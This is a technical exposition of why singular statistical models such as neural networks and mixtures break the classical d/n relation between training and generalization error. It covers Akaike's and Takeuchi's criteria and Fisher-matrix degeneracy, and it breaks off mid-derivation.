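# Why singular statistical models break the classical relation between training error and generalization error

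## The classical relation between training and generalization error

Statistical learning fits a model to a finite sample and then applies it to new data. The fitted model almost always does better on the sample, because the fitting procedure chose parameters to suit that sample, including its chance features. This difference in error is the generalization gap. For a large class of models, statisticians can predict the average gap without any new data. If such a model has d adjustable parameters and is fitted to n observations, its expected gap is about d/n. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike used this relation to build a criterion for choosing between models, which is still probably the best known of its kind.

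Neural networks, mixtures and most other models with layers or hidden variables are singular, meaning they violate the conditions behind the classical relation, so their parameter count gives the wrong gap between training and generalization error. Since about 2000, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and others have worked out what replaces the classical relation, in work known as singular learning theory. The classical derivation comes first, because each of its steps uses a particular property of the model.

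### Distributions, losses and the two errors

Suppose the observations x₁, …, xₙ come independently from an unknown distribution q(x), the true distribution. A parametric model is a family of candidate distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter vector w with d components. For a coin, w is a single number, the probability of heads. The true distribution is called realizable if some parameter w₀ makes p(x|w₀) identical to q(x).

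The log loss of a parameter w on an observation x is −log p(x|w), using the natural logarithm. The loss is zero if the model gave the observed outcome probability 1, and 0.693 if it gave it probability ½. The training loss is the average log loss over the sample, and the generalization loss is the average over new data.

Even the true distribution has a positive average loss if the data are random at all, so it makes sense to measure a model against it. The training error is the average over the n sample points of log q(xᵢ) − log p(xᵢ|w), and the generalization error is the average of the same quantity over new data:

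K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ] dx

This integral is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and the model's probability of heads is 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204. The training error, by contrast, is negative whenever the fitted model gives the sample a higher probability than the true distribution does, and fitting usually causes this.

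The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), written ŵ, is the parameter that gives the training data the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest training loss. For the coin, it is the observed fraction of heads. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior distribution φ(w) over parameters, multiply it by the probability that each w gives to the data, and rescale the product so that it integrates to one. The result, called the posterior, is a distribution over parameters, whereas the MLE is a single parameter.

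The Fisher information matrix I(w) is the covariance matrix of the gradient of log p(x|w) with respect to w, where x is drawn from p(x|w) itself. For the coin, it is a single number, 1/(w(1 − w)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. A large value means that a small change in w changes the probabilities a lot, so we can use data to distinguish nearby parameters.

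The same matrix also measures curvature. Every p(x|w) integrates to one, so the second derivatives of that integral are zero, and writing this out in terms of log p shows that the covariance of the gradient equals minus the average matrix of second derivatives of log p. Near w₀, therefore, the divergence is a quadratic bowl with the Fisher matrix as its shape:

K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I (w − w₀)

For the fair coin and the guess of 0.6 the right-hand side is ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02, against the exact 0.0204.

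Watanabe (2018), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, calls a model regular if no two parameters give the same distribution and its Fisher matrix is positive definite at every parameter. A positive definite matrix describes a bowl that curves upward in every direction, and it is always invertible.

### The derivation

We assume the model is regular and can represent the true distribution. Lₙ(w) is the training loss at w and L(w) is the expected loss at w on new data, so K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀).

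As n grows, the training loss at each w approaches the expected loss, by the law of large numbers. Under mild conditions, the MLE therefore approaches the parameter that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Information Criterion* (Doucet, 2008) starts its argument from this result. In a regular, realizable model, w₀ is the unique minimizer, so for large n the estimate is close to w₀ and a Taylor expansion around w₀ makes sense.

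At ŵ the gradient of the training loss is zero. Expanding that gradient around w₀ to first order, which amounts to expanding the loss itself to second order, gives

0 ≈ ∇Lₙ(w₀) + ∇²Lₙ(w₀) (ŵ − w₀)

Two standard theorems settle the terms on the right. The gradient ∇Lₙ(w₀) is an average of n independent vectors, each with mean zero (w₀ minimizes the expected loss) and covariance I. By the central limit theorem, √n times this average tends to a normal distribution with covariance I. The second-derivative matrix ∇²Lₙ(w₀) is also an average, and by the law of large numbers it tends to its expected value, which is again I. Solving for the estimation error means multiplying the normal vector by I⁻¹, and its covariance becomes I⁻¹ I I⁻¹ = I⁻¹. Hence

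√n (ŵ − w₀) → N(0, I⁻¹)

For large n, the MLE ŵ of a regular model is approximately normally distributed around the true parameter with covariance I⁻¹/n. This property is called asymptotic normality. The posterior is also approximately normal, with the same covariance but centred near ŵ.

The generalization error of ŵ is K(ŵ) ≈ ½ (ŵ − w₀)ᵀ I (ŵ − w₀). Since the covariance of ŵ − w₀ is I⁻¹/n, n(ŵ − w₀)ᵀ I (ŵ − w₀) is a sum of squares of d independent standard normal variables. This sum has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom and mean d, so the expected generalization error is d/(2n).

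Because of this cancellation, every parameter contributes ½ · 1/n, so only the number of parameters matters. A small error in a sensitive parameter makes predictions much worse, but the data determine that parameter precisely, while an insensitive parameter is estimated less precisely and its errors have less effect. For the coin, the variance of the fraction of heads is w(1 − w)/n and the Fisher information is 1/(w(1 − w)), so their product is 1/n whether the coin is fair or heavily biased.

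For the training error, expand Lₙ around ŵ. The first-order term vanishes there, and

Lₙ(w₀) ≈ Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ (ŵ − w₀)ᵀ I (ŵ − w₀)

Since q(x) = p(x|w₀), the training error is Lₙ(ŵ) − Lₙ(w₀). This is the same quadratic form as the generalization error but with a minus sign, so its expected value is −d/(2n). The expected generalization gap, which is the expected generalization error minus the expected training error, is therefore d/(2n) + d/(2n) = d/n.

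So the gap has two equal halves. The fitted parameter beats the true one on the training data by d/(2n), and loses to it on new data by the same amount. Suppose that 100 flips of a fair coin come up heads 60 times. The fitted model has a training error of −0.0201 and a generalization error of +0.0204. (Both are about four times the expected 1/(2n) = 0.005, because 60 heads is a two-standard-deviation accident.)

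Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, describe the equality of the two errors up to sign as an antisymmetry. They also relate the training error to the likelihood ratio, which is the maximized log likelihood minus the log likelihood of the true distribution. It equals −n times the training error, so its mean determines the expected training error. In a regular model that mean is d/2. Amari and colleagues, like many statisticians, use twice this quantity, which has a chi-square distribution with mean d.

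The argument in most textbooks is incomplete, because asymptotic normality describes the distribution of ŵ − w₀, whereas the relation concerns the mean of its square, and the first does not determine the second. For example, a variable that equals n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise tends to zero, yet its mean is 1 for every n. Rare samples with very bad estimates could in principle contribute to the average error in the same way. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection*, observe that the standard references assume this does not happen, and they supply conditions that rule it out. The second derivatives of the log likelihood must not change too abruptly with the parameter, the gradient and the second derivatives must have bounded second moments, and the fourth moment of √n (ŵ − w₀) must stay bounded as n grows. Under these conditions each half of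 the gap converges, even for weakly dependent data such as many time series. The added conditions do not change the value d/n.

### A case with no approximation

Let the true distribution be normal in d dimensions, with unknown mean μ and variance one in every direction. Let the model be all such distributions, with the mean as the parameter. The log likelihood is exactly quadratic, the Fisher matrix is the identity matrix everywhere, and the MLE is the sample mean x̄.

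The divergence between two of these distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so the generalization error is ½‖x̄ − μ‖². The training error is the average of ½‖xᵢ − x̄‖² − ½‖xᵢ − μ‖², which simplifies to −½‖x̄ − μ‖². Each coordinate of x̄ − μ has variance 1/n, so the expected squared distance is d/n. For every n, the expected generalization error is therefore d/(2n) and the expected training error is −d/(2n).

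With d = 10 parameters and n = 1,000 observations, the expected generalization error is +0.005 and the expected training error is −0.005, a gap of 0.01. The true distribution has an average log loss of 14.189, so the fitted model has an expected loss of 14.184 on the training data and 14.194 on new data.

The gap varies randomly from sample to sample. Here it equals ‖x̄ − μ‖², which has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The relation d/n gives the average gap over many samples of the same size.

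### Akaike's criterion

The generalization loss is what a statistician wants to know, and it depends on the unknown q. The training loss is available. Since the expected difference is d/n, adding d/n to the training loss gives an estimate of the generalization loss that is right on average for large n. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is this estimate multiplied by 2n:

AIC = −2 × (maximized log likelihood) + 2d

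Among candidate models, the one with the lowest AIC has the lowest estimated loss on new data. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) presents the AIC penalty as a correction for bias, because the maximized log likelihood overstates the model's fit to a new sample of the same size by an amount that tends to the number of free parameters.

The estimate can be far off in a single sample. In the normal example, the training loss varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the correction of 0.01, because some samples contain more extreme points than others. *Network Information Criterion* (Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, 1994) gives the general form of the problem, in which the training loss contains a random term of order 1/√n that, for large n, is much larger than a correction of order 1/n.

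The method still works when one model contains the other. If the smaller model already approximates the truth well, the random term is practically the same for both and cancels in the comparison. If the smaller model is a poor approximation, the difference in fit is large enough to decide the comparison despite the random term. The term need not cancel between models that are not nested, and Murata and colleagues advise against using criteria of this type to compare them. They credit the warning to the statistician Kei Takeuchi and complain that people who apply AIC still do not know it well.

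In the ten-dimensional example, suppose that the last five components of μ are zero, and compare the full model with a smaller one that fixes those five at zero. Twice the difference in log likelihood has a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom, and AIC selects the larger model when it exceeds 10, which happens in about 7.5 percent of samples. If the five components were each 0.1, the smaller model would have a permanent error of 0.025, ten times the 0.0025 that estimating them adds to the larger model's error, and AIC would almost always select the larger model.

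AIC also does not show whether a particular sample happened to produce a good model, at least in the normal example. The training loss there depends only on how the sample points scatter around their own mean, and for normal data that scatter is statistically independent of the distance between x̄ and μ. A sample mean far from μ produces a worse model but does not change AIC on average. The training error falls in such a sample by as much as the generalization error rises, but computing it requires knowing the true distribution.

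### Takeuchi's correction for a wrong model

So far some parameter has reproduced the truth exactly. Usually none does. The MLE then approaches the parameter w* whose distribution is closest to q in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the derivation goes through with one change. The Fisher matrix appeared in two roles, as the covariance of the gradient and as the average curvature. With a misspecified model the two roles belong to two different matrices, both of them averages over the true distribution:

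I = the covariance matrix of ∇ log p(x|w*) when x comes from q

J = minus the average of ∇² log p(x|w*) when x comes from q

The matrix I measures how much the gradient varies between observations, and J measures how steeply the expected loss rises around w*. The estimation error √n (ŵ − w*) now has covariance J⁻¹ I J⁻¹. Its quadratic form with matrix J has mean tr(IJ⁻¹), where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The expected generalization error is K(w*) + tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n), where K(w*) is the error that no amount of data removes. The expected training error is K(w*) − tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n), so the gap between the two is tr(IJ⁻¹)/n.

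Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC), from 1976, puts this trace where AIC has d:

TIC = −2 × (maximized log likelihood) + 2 tr(IJ⁻¹)

When the model is right, I = J, so the product is the identity matrix, its trace is d, and TIC reduces to AIC. In practice, one has to estimate both matrices from the sample.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, use the normal mean to show how the matrices can differ. The model has unit variance, but the data have covariance matrix Σ. J is then still the identity while I is Σ, and they remain different however much data there is. The gap between training and generalization error is the trace of Σ divided by n. If the true variance is 2 in each of ten directions and n = 1,000, the gap is 0.02, twice what AIC predicts. If the true variance is ½, it is 0.005. The effective number of parameters can be larger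 or smaller than the actual number, depending on whether the model understates or overstates the noise.

Murata and colleagues extended the result from log loss to other losses, with or without a penalty on large parameters, and to a parameter reached by stochastic gradient descent rather than the exact optimum. With a small constant step size and a starting point near the optimum, the parameter keeps fluctuating around the minimum of the training loss. To leading order, these fluctuations raise training and generalization loss equally, so the gap between them does not change.

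Thomas and colleagues trained small networks, including one with a single hidden layer on 2,000 images of house numbers, and found that TIC followed the measured gap more closely than the parameter count did. This is encouraging, but many eigenvalues of J were close to zero, and the researchers helped the calculation by discarding the small ones before inverting the matrix. They also computed the matrices on test data, which a prediction from the training set could not use.

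Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, training more than 5,000 models with 12 architectures on four datasets. Approximate TIC values correlated well with the gap only near the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that training hardly changes its parameters and its output is almost a linear function of them. Away from that regime, the correlation disappeared. Naganuma and colleagues justify TIC for wide networks by assuming a unique minimizer and an asymptotically normal estimator. However, they identify this case in practice by a high ratio of parameters to data, whereas the classical derivation requires a low one. The correlation is better read as an empirical finding about wide networks than as a confirmation of the classical formula.

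### What the derivation assumed

Four premises carried the argument from the log likelihood to d/n, or to tr(IJ⁻¹)/n when the model is wrong.

1. A single parameter minimizes the expected loss, and it lies inside the parameter space rather than on its edge. The Taylor expansion needs one fixed point to expand around, and the MLE has to settle near it.

2. The matrix J, which is the Fisher matrix when the model is right, has an inverse at that point. The covariance of the MLE contains J⁻¹, and the count of one unit per parameter comes from multiplying J by its inverse. If the expected loss is flat in some direction, the formula for the variance in that direction divides by zero. Murata and colleagues already knew of the difficulty: when two hidden units of a network have identical incoming weights, the inverse does not exist. They expected that a limiting value of the trace would still serve.

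3. The log likelihood is close to quadratic over the whole region where the MLE is likely to fall. In a regular model that region shrinks like 1/√n, and the cubic and higher terms become negligible. If the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance in some direction, the quadratic term is missing there, and the estimate wanders over a wider region than 1/√n.

4. The number of observations is large against the number of parameters. The normal mean is exceptional in needing no such condition. Linear regression with d normally distributed inputs and known noise variance is more typical. Its expected training error is exactly −d/(2n), but its expected generalization error is d/(2(n − d − 1)). For d = 10 and n = 1,000 that is 0.00506, close to the classical 0.005. For d = 500 and the same n it is 0.501, twice the classical 0.25, even though the model is regular and contains the truth.

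## What makes a model singular

The derivation of d/n needed a single best parameter and an invertible matrix at that parameter. A model can meet either requirement while failing the other.

A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions, so that p(x|w) = p(x|w′) for every x only when w = w′. Otherwise it is nonidentifiable. The Fisher matrix I(w) is singular if it has no inverse. Since I(w) is a covariance matrix, this happens only if uᵀ I(w) u = 0 for some direction u in parameter space. That expression is the variance of the derivative of log p(x|w) along u. The derivative has mean zero, so if its variance is zero, it is zero for practically every x. A small step along u then leaves the probabilities unchanged to first order.

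Whether w is identifiable depends on every other parameter, however distant, whereas the Fisher matrix at w depends only on the immediate neighbourhood of w. *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) calls a parameter singular if the Fisher matrix has no inverse there, and unidentifiable if at least one other parameter gives the same distribution. A model is singular if it has a parameter of either kind. Some papers, such as *The Loss Kernel* (2025), define singularity by the Fisher matrix alone. That paper treats singularity as a geometric property that depends on how parameters map to distributions, not on any method of learning.

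The two failures overlap. If a whole curve of parameters gives the same distribution, log p(x|w) is constant along the curve, so its derivative along the curve is zero and the Fisher matrix is singular at every point there. Most models of practical interest fail both conditions in this way.

### One failure without the other

The model N(w³, 1), a normal distribution with mean w³ and variance one, is identifiable because different numbers have different cubes. The derivative of its log density with respect to w is 3w²(x − w³), which has variance 9w⁴. The Fisher information is therefore 9 at w = 1, only 0.0009 at w = 0.1, and zero at w = 0. If the true mean is zero, the divergence is K(w) = ½w⁶, so an error of 0.1 in w produces a divergence of 0.0000005. In a regular model with Fisher information 1, the same error would produce a divergence of about 0.005.

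*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) measures this kind of flatness with a whole number k. At a distance t from the true parameter along a given direction, the divergence grows like t²ᵏ and the Fisher information in that direction grows like t²ᵏ⁻². When k = 1, the divergence has ordinary quadratic growth. The model N(w³, 1) has k = 3, so its divergence grows like t⁶ and its Fisher information like t⁴.

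The classical derivation solves 0 ≈ ∇Lₙ(w₀) + ∇²Lₙ(w₀)(ŵ − w₀) for the estimation error. For N(w³, 1) with w₀ = 0, both derivatives are zero for every sample, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0. The MLE still exists and is the cube root of the sample mean. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) shows with simulated samples that the log likelihood has its maximum at this value and only an inflection point at zero.

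For the opposite case, let the data be two-dimensional and normal, with identity covariance matrix and mean (cos t, sin t) for any real t. Adding 2π to t changes nothing, so infinitely many parameters give each distribution. But the mean moves along the circle at unit speed as t changes, so the Fisher information is 1 everywhere. The model is singular by definition, but the Taylor expansion still works around whichever copy of the true parameter is nearest to the estimate, because the expected loss has a separate quadratic minimum at each copy.

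Neural networks have finite symmetries of the same harmless kind. In a network with one hidden layer, exchanging two hidden units together with their weights leaves the output unchanged. So does reversing the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, if its activation function is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Three hidden units have 3! = 6 orders and 2³ = 8 choices of sign, hence 48 copies of each parameter. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, settled exactly when the Fisher matrix of such a network is singular. The theorem is for the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is a shifted and rescaled tanh. If the inputs can fall anywhere, the matrix is singular if and only if the network has a redundant hidden unit, meaning one of the following:

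- All the unit's incoming weights are zero, so its output is constant.
- All its outgoing weights are zero.
- Another unit has the same incoming weights and bias, possibly with all signs reversed.

A network whose three hidden units are all needed thus has an invertible Fisher matrix at each of its 48 copies.

### A product, a hidden unit and a mixture

Both conditions fail in the simple model N(ab, 1), a normal distribution whose mean is the product of two parameters. The derivatives of the log density with respect to a and b are b(x − ab) and a(x − ab). These are proportional to each other, so the Fisher matrix, with b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off it, has determinant a²b² − (ab)² = 0 everywhere.

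The set of true parameters depends on the true mean. If the mean is 1, the set is the hyperbola ab = 1, which consists of two smooth curves. If the mean is 0, the set is ab = 0, the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, and the divergence is K = ½a²b². From the point (1, 0), K grows as ½b² when b moves away from 0, but from (0.1, 0) it grows only as 0.005b². At the origin, K has no quadratic term in any direction, and along the diagonal a = b = t it equals ½t⁴.

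A single hidden unit has a similar cross. Let the output be y = a·tanh(bx) + ε, where x is a random input and ε is standard normal noise. Amari and colleagues use this model, with a vector of inputs, as their first example. The derivative of the log density with respect to either parameter is ε times the derivative of a·tanh(bx). Since ε has variance one and is independent of x, the Fisher matrix contains averages over the inputs alone:

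I_aa = E[tanh²(bx)]

I_ab = a E[x tanh(bx) sech²(bx)]

I_bb = a² E[x² sech⁴(bx)]

where sech² is the derivative of tanh. Setting one parameter to zero gives

I(0, b) = diag(E[tanh²(bx)], 0) and I(a, 0) = diag(0, a² E[x²])

where diag denotes a matrix with the listed entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With standard normal inputs, I(0, 1) has the entries 0.394 and 0. If the outgoing weight a is zero, no amount of data can determine b, because b has no effect on the output, and if b is zero the same holds for a. At the origin all four entries are zero.

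Away from the cross, the matrix is invertible, because tanh(bx) and x·sech²(bx) are not proportional as functions of x. Unlike the product model, the tanh unit therefore has two genuine parameters except where ab = 0, where it loses one.

The third example is a mixture of two normal distributions with variance one, for data from two groups when nobody recorded which observation belongs to which. The density is

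p(x|a, μ₁, μ₂) = a ψ(x − μ₁) + (1 − a) ψ(x − μ₂)

where ψ is the standard normal density and a is the share of the first group. Suppose the truth is a single normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance one. The mixture has variance 1 + a(1 − a)(μ₁ − μ₂)², so it can match the truth only if a = 0, a = 1 or μ₁ = μ₂. The mean must match as well, and this leaves three lines in the three-dimensional parameter space:

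- a = 0 and μ₂ = μ₀, with μ₁ free
- a = 1 and μ₁ = μ₀, with μ₂ free
- μ₁ = μ₂ = μ₀, with a free

The last line joins the other two, meeting one at a = 0 and the other at a = 1.

The rank of the Fisher matrix is the number of independent directions in which a small step changes the distribution to first order. For a true mixture of two distinct groups, the rank is 3. On the first two lines it is 2 (except where they meet the third), since only the mean of the empty group has no effect. On the third line it is 1, because changing a has no effect and moving the two means apart while keeping the overall mean fixed has no first-order effect. To leading order, moving the means apart in this way produces a divergence of ¼a²(1 − a)²u⁴ from the single normal distribution, where u is the distance between the means. For two groups of equal size whose means are half a standard deviation apart, the divergence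 is only about 0.001.

*Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* uses a two-parameter mixture in which one group's mean is fixed at zero and the other group has share a and mean μ. If the true distribution is N(0, 1), the divergence near the origin is about ½a²μ², the same function as in the product model.

### Why hidden variables and layers produce such sets

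In the tanh unit and the mixture, one parameter determines how much a component contributes, and others determine what the component is like. When the contribution is zero, the distribution does not depend on the other parameters. So the data contain no information about the mean of a group with no members, or about the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weight is zero.

The other source of singularity is identical components. The data depend only on the total over hidden units or hidden groups, so they can't determine how two identical components divide their share of that total. For example, two tanh units with the same incoming weight b contribute (a₁ + a₂)·tanh(bx), so the data can determine the sum of the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ but not their individual values.

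Both effects appear whenever a model is larger than it needs to be. In *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu considers a network with two tanh units and seven parameters when the true function is a single unit, b₀·tanh(a₀x). The network produces this function if the second unit's outgoing weight is zero, whatever its incoming weight and bias, so these parameters form a two-dimensional surface. It also does so if the two units are identical and their outgoing weights sum to b₀. In general, a continuum of parameters gives the true function if and only if a network with fewer hidden units could produce it. The larger model therefore contains the smaller one, and each distribution in the smaller model corresponds to a whole set of parameters in the larger one.

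A model can be singular without layers. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* gives the example of a regression line that is flat except for a jump at an unknown point. If the jump has height zero, its location has no effect on the line. But hidden structure is the usual cause of singularity. Watanabe (2022) concludes in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that almost all models that extract hidden structure are singular. The paper lists neural networks, mixtures of normal, Poisson and multinomial distributions, latent Dirichlet allocation (a model of topics in text), matrix factorizations, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models.

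### Degeneracy that new coordinates remove

A singular Fisher matrix sometimes means only that the model has surplus parameters. If the matrix has the same rank r at every parameter near w, one can choose new coordinates there so that r of them determine the distribution and the other d − r have no effect. Dropping the surplus coordinates leaves a regular model with r parameters. When the rank is constant in this way near every true parameter, the classical argument works with r in place of d. In the product model with true mean 1, for instance, the new coordinates are c = ab and b. Only c affects the distribution, so the gap is 1/n rather than the 2/n expected from counting parameters.

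Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output z if z is positive and zero otherwise, are a common case. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, prove that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is therefore singular at every parameter, unless all weights and biases of the hidden units are zero. So a singular matrix doesn't show that such a network is too large. Requiring each unit's incoming weights and bias to form a vector of length one removes this rescaling symmetry. In a network with three inputs, five hidden ReLUs and one output, it removes five of the 26 parameters. As Murfet and colleagues point out, rescaling is only one source of degeneracy. Units can still be redundant without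 it.

Matrix factorization has a larger symmetry. Suppose a model predicts a vector y as BAx plus noise, where B is a 2 × 2 matrix and A is a 2 × 3 matrix. For any invertible 2 × 2 matrix C, the pair BC⁻¹ and CA gives the same product as B and A. The six entries of BA determine the distribution, so four of the ten parameters are surplus. Murfet and colleagues analyze this model for matrices of general size and find that the true parameters form a smooth surface and that the divergence rises quadratically as the parameters move off it. Their argument requires the true product to have full rank, though they do not state this condition. If the true product is zero, for example, either factor can be zero while the other is arbitrary, and the set of true parameters crosses itself as it does for N(ab, 1), the 1 × 1 case.

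A hidden variable can also produce only surplus parameters. *Stochastic Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2012) gives a mixture of two coins as its simplest singular model. With probability a, one flips a coin that lands heads with probability b₁, and otherwise a coin that lands heads with probability b₂. The paper lists the same three lines of true parameters as for the normal mixture, but the list is incomplete. A single flip depends only on the overall probability of heads, ab₁ + (1 − a)b₂, so the true parameters form a smooth two-dimensional surface that contains the three lines, and the model has one real parameter and two surplus ones. The three lines would be correct if each observation consisted of two flips of the same coin. If the coins differ and both can be chosen, two heads are then more likely than the square of the overall probability of heads, so the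 mixture cannot match a single coin.

### Degeneracy that they do not remove

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves the rank of the Fisher matrix at every point, so it cannot remove a drop in rank that occurs at some parameters but not at their neighbours. For the tanh unit, the rank is 2 away from the cross, 1 on its arms and 0 at its centre. Neither parameter is redundant around the cross, since b has no effect when a = 0 but does when a is nonzero.

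Sometimes a change of parameters removes a singularity even though it is not smooth in both directions. The Fisher matrix of N(w³, 1) drops from rank 1 to rank 0 at w = 0, but using the mean θ = w³ as the parameter gives the regular model N(θ, 1). The inverse change, w = θ^(1/3), is not smooth because the cube root has infinite slope at zero. A more practical case is the skew-normal distribution, which adds an asymmetry parameter δ to the normal distribution. At δ = 0, a little skewness has the same first-order effect as a shift in location, so the Fisher matrix is singular although the model is identifiable. *Skew-symmetric distributions and Fisher information* (2012) first separates the two effects, then replaces δ with its cube or, in related families, with its square or fourth power, keeping the sign of δ.

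These changes work because the distributions form a smooth family, and the problem lies only in how the parameters label them. The maximum likelihood fit does not depend on this labelling. In N(ab, 1) it is always the normal distribution centred on the sample mean, so the gap is 1/n even when the true mean is zero and the true set is a cross. Bayesian estimation, however, starts from a prior over the parameters. A prior that is uniform in w has a density proportional to |θ|^(−2/3) in terms of the mean θ, which is infinite at θ = 0. This is one reason the posterior can behave differently from the MLE in the same model.

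With the tanh unit and the normal mixture, the set of distributions is itself irregular. Starting from the zero function, increasing a moves the model in the direction of tanh(x) if b = 1, or tanh(2x) if b = 2. In a regular model, the sum of two possible directions is also a possible direction, so the directions form a flat space. But tanh(x) + tanh(2x) is not a multiple of any tanh(bx), and a single unit cannot produce it even approximately in the limit of small weights. Amari and colleagues describe the set as a cone with its tip at the zero function. The tip remains whatever parameters one uses, and it is why the MLE is not asymptotically normal there.

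### When a singular model misbehaves

Whether a singular model breaks the classical relation depends on the true distribution. If the true function is 2·tanh(x), only the parameters (2, 1) and (−2, −1) produce it, the Fisher matrix is invertible at both, and the gap tends to 2/n, as in any regular model with two parameters. The classical relation fails if the output is unrelated to the input, because every parameter on the cross, where at least one coordinate is zero, then gives the true distribution. Watanabe's review calls the truth regular for a model if a single parameter minimizes the expected loss and the loss curves upward in every direction around it. The two parameters for 2·tanh(x) don't meet the uniqueness condition, but the classical relation still holds for isolated minimizers like these two.

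Amari and colleagues add that the truth must also be far enough from the singular points. The distance needed depends on the sample size. In the earlier example, the means of the two groups are half a standard deviation apart. With 100 observations, treating the groups as one adds about 0.001 to the divergence, while estimating one regular parameter adds 1/(2n) = 0.005. The smaller model is therefore sufficient for practical purposes, and the larger one behaves much as it does at a singular point.

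People use criteria like AIC because they do not know the right model size, so they cannot be sure of avoiding models that are too large. To choose the number of groups in a mixture, for example, a statistician fits one group, then two, then three and so on. If the true distribution has two groups, every larger candidate has its best parameters at singular points, and AIC's correction for those candidates relies on assumptions that do not hold.

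### From pathology to ordinary case

Amari and colleagues trace remarks on the strange behaviour of the likelihood ratio in singular models back to Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl in 1939, but report that most later work excluded these models as pathological. Some statisticians did study them. In 1959 Samuel Silvey proposed imposing constraints on the parameters to obtain a generalized inverse of the Fisher matrix, which has no ordinary inverse in these models, and in 1985 John Hartigan analysed the likelihood ratio of the normal mixture.

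In 1993 Katsuyuki Hagiwara, Naohiro Toda and Shiro Usui tried to use AIC to choose the number of hidden units in a perceptron, a layered network. AIC had a reputation for selecting poorly among such networks, and they traced the failure to the model's singular structure. Amari and colleagues credit them with noticing this first. Murata and colleagues published their network information criterion in 1994. Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues (2001), in *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression*, report the objection that the expansion behind that criterion is not valid when the target function belongs to the assumed family of networks. By Fukumizu's theorem, the problem arises when the target needs fewer hidden units than the network has.

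Fukumizu proposed deleting redundant units during training to keep the Fisher matrix invertible. The procedure removes a unit when doing so changes the network's function by less than a threshold proportional to 1/n, which is about the size of the estimation error. In one test, a network with three hidden units learned a function that needed only one, and the procedure removed the extra units as the data accumulated.

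## Why the maximum likelihood estimator loses its normal limit

The classical derivation fails when the Fisher matrix is singular, but that failure alone doesn't determine how the estimator behaves. In the model N(w³, 1) with true mean zero, the MLE ŵ is the cube root of the sample mean of n observations, so n^(1/6)·ŵ has the same distribution as the cube root of a standard normal variable. This distribution has peaks near −0.93 and +0.93, and its density is zero at the true value. Even with a million observations, a typical error in w is about 0.1.

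Yet the gap between training and generalization error is still 1/n, both in this model and in the product model N(ab, 1), because the fitted distribution is N(x̄, 1) in each. When the true mean is zero, the log likelihood ratio of both models is ½n x̄², which is half a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. The estimates of a and b in the product model also have no normal limit, because every point on the hyperbola ab = x̄ fits equally well.

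The shape of the set of distributions around the truth therefore matters more for predicting the gap than the distribution of the estimated parameters, which can be odd without making the gap hard to predict. In these two models that set is a smooth line, while in the tanh unit and the normal mixture it is a cone with the truth at its tip.

### Distance and direction

Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat (1999), in *Testing the Order of a Model Using Locally Conic Parametrization*, reduce the problem to choosing which of the many parameters that give the true distribution to expand the log likelihood around, and finding what should replace the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Their answer, which they introduced in Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat (1995), *Testing in locally conic models, and application to mixture models*, is to describe every distribution near the true one by a distance t ≥ 0 and a direction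 ω. At t = 0 the distribution is the true one for every ω. For a fixed ω, the distributions form a one-dimensional model that is regular in t, with t scaled so that the Fisher information at t = 0 is 1. A model that can be described this way is called locally conic.

For example, suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1) and the model adds a second component with weight a and mean μ, so the density is (1 − a)ψ(x) + aψ(x − μ), where ψ is the standard normal density. The direction is μ, and the distance is t = a√(exp(μ²) − 1). When t is zero, μ has no effect on the density, so only the direction is nonidentifiable. For the tanh unit a·tanh(bx), the direction consists of b and the sign of a, and the distance is |a| times the root mean square of tanh(bx).

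With ω fixed, the classical argument works for the single parameter t. Let s(x, ω) be the derivative of the log density with respect to t at t = 0, which has mean zero and variance one under the truth. Define

Yₙ(ω) = (1/√n) Σ s(xᵢ, ω)

By the central limit theorem, Yₙ(ω) is approximately standard normal for large n. A second-order expansion around t = 0 shows that moving a distance t in direction ω changes the log likelihood by about

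√n t Yₙ(ω) − ½ n t²

If Yₙ(ω) is positive, the best distance is Yₙ(ω)/√n and the log likelihood rises by ½Yₙ(ω)². If it is negative, the best distance is zero. The MLE uses the direction with the largest gain, so

likelihood ratio → ½ max Y(ω)²

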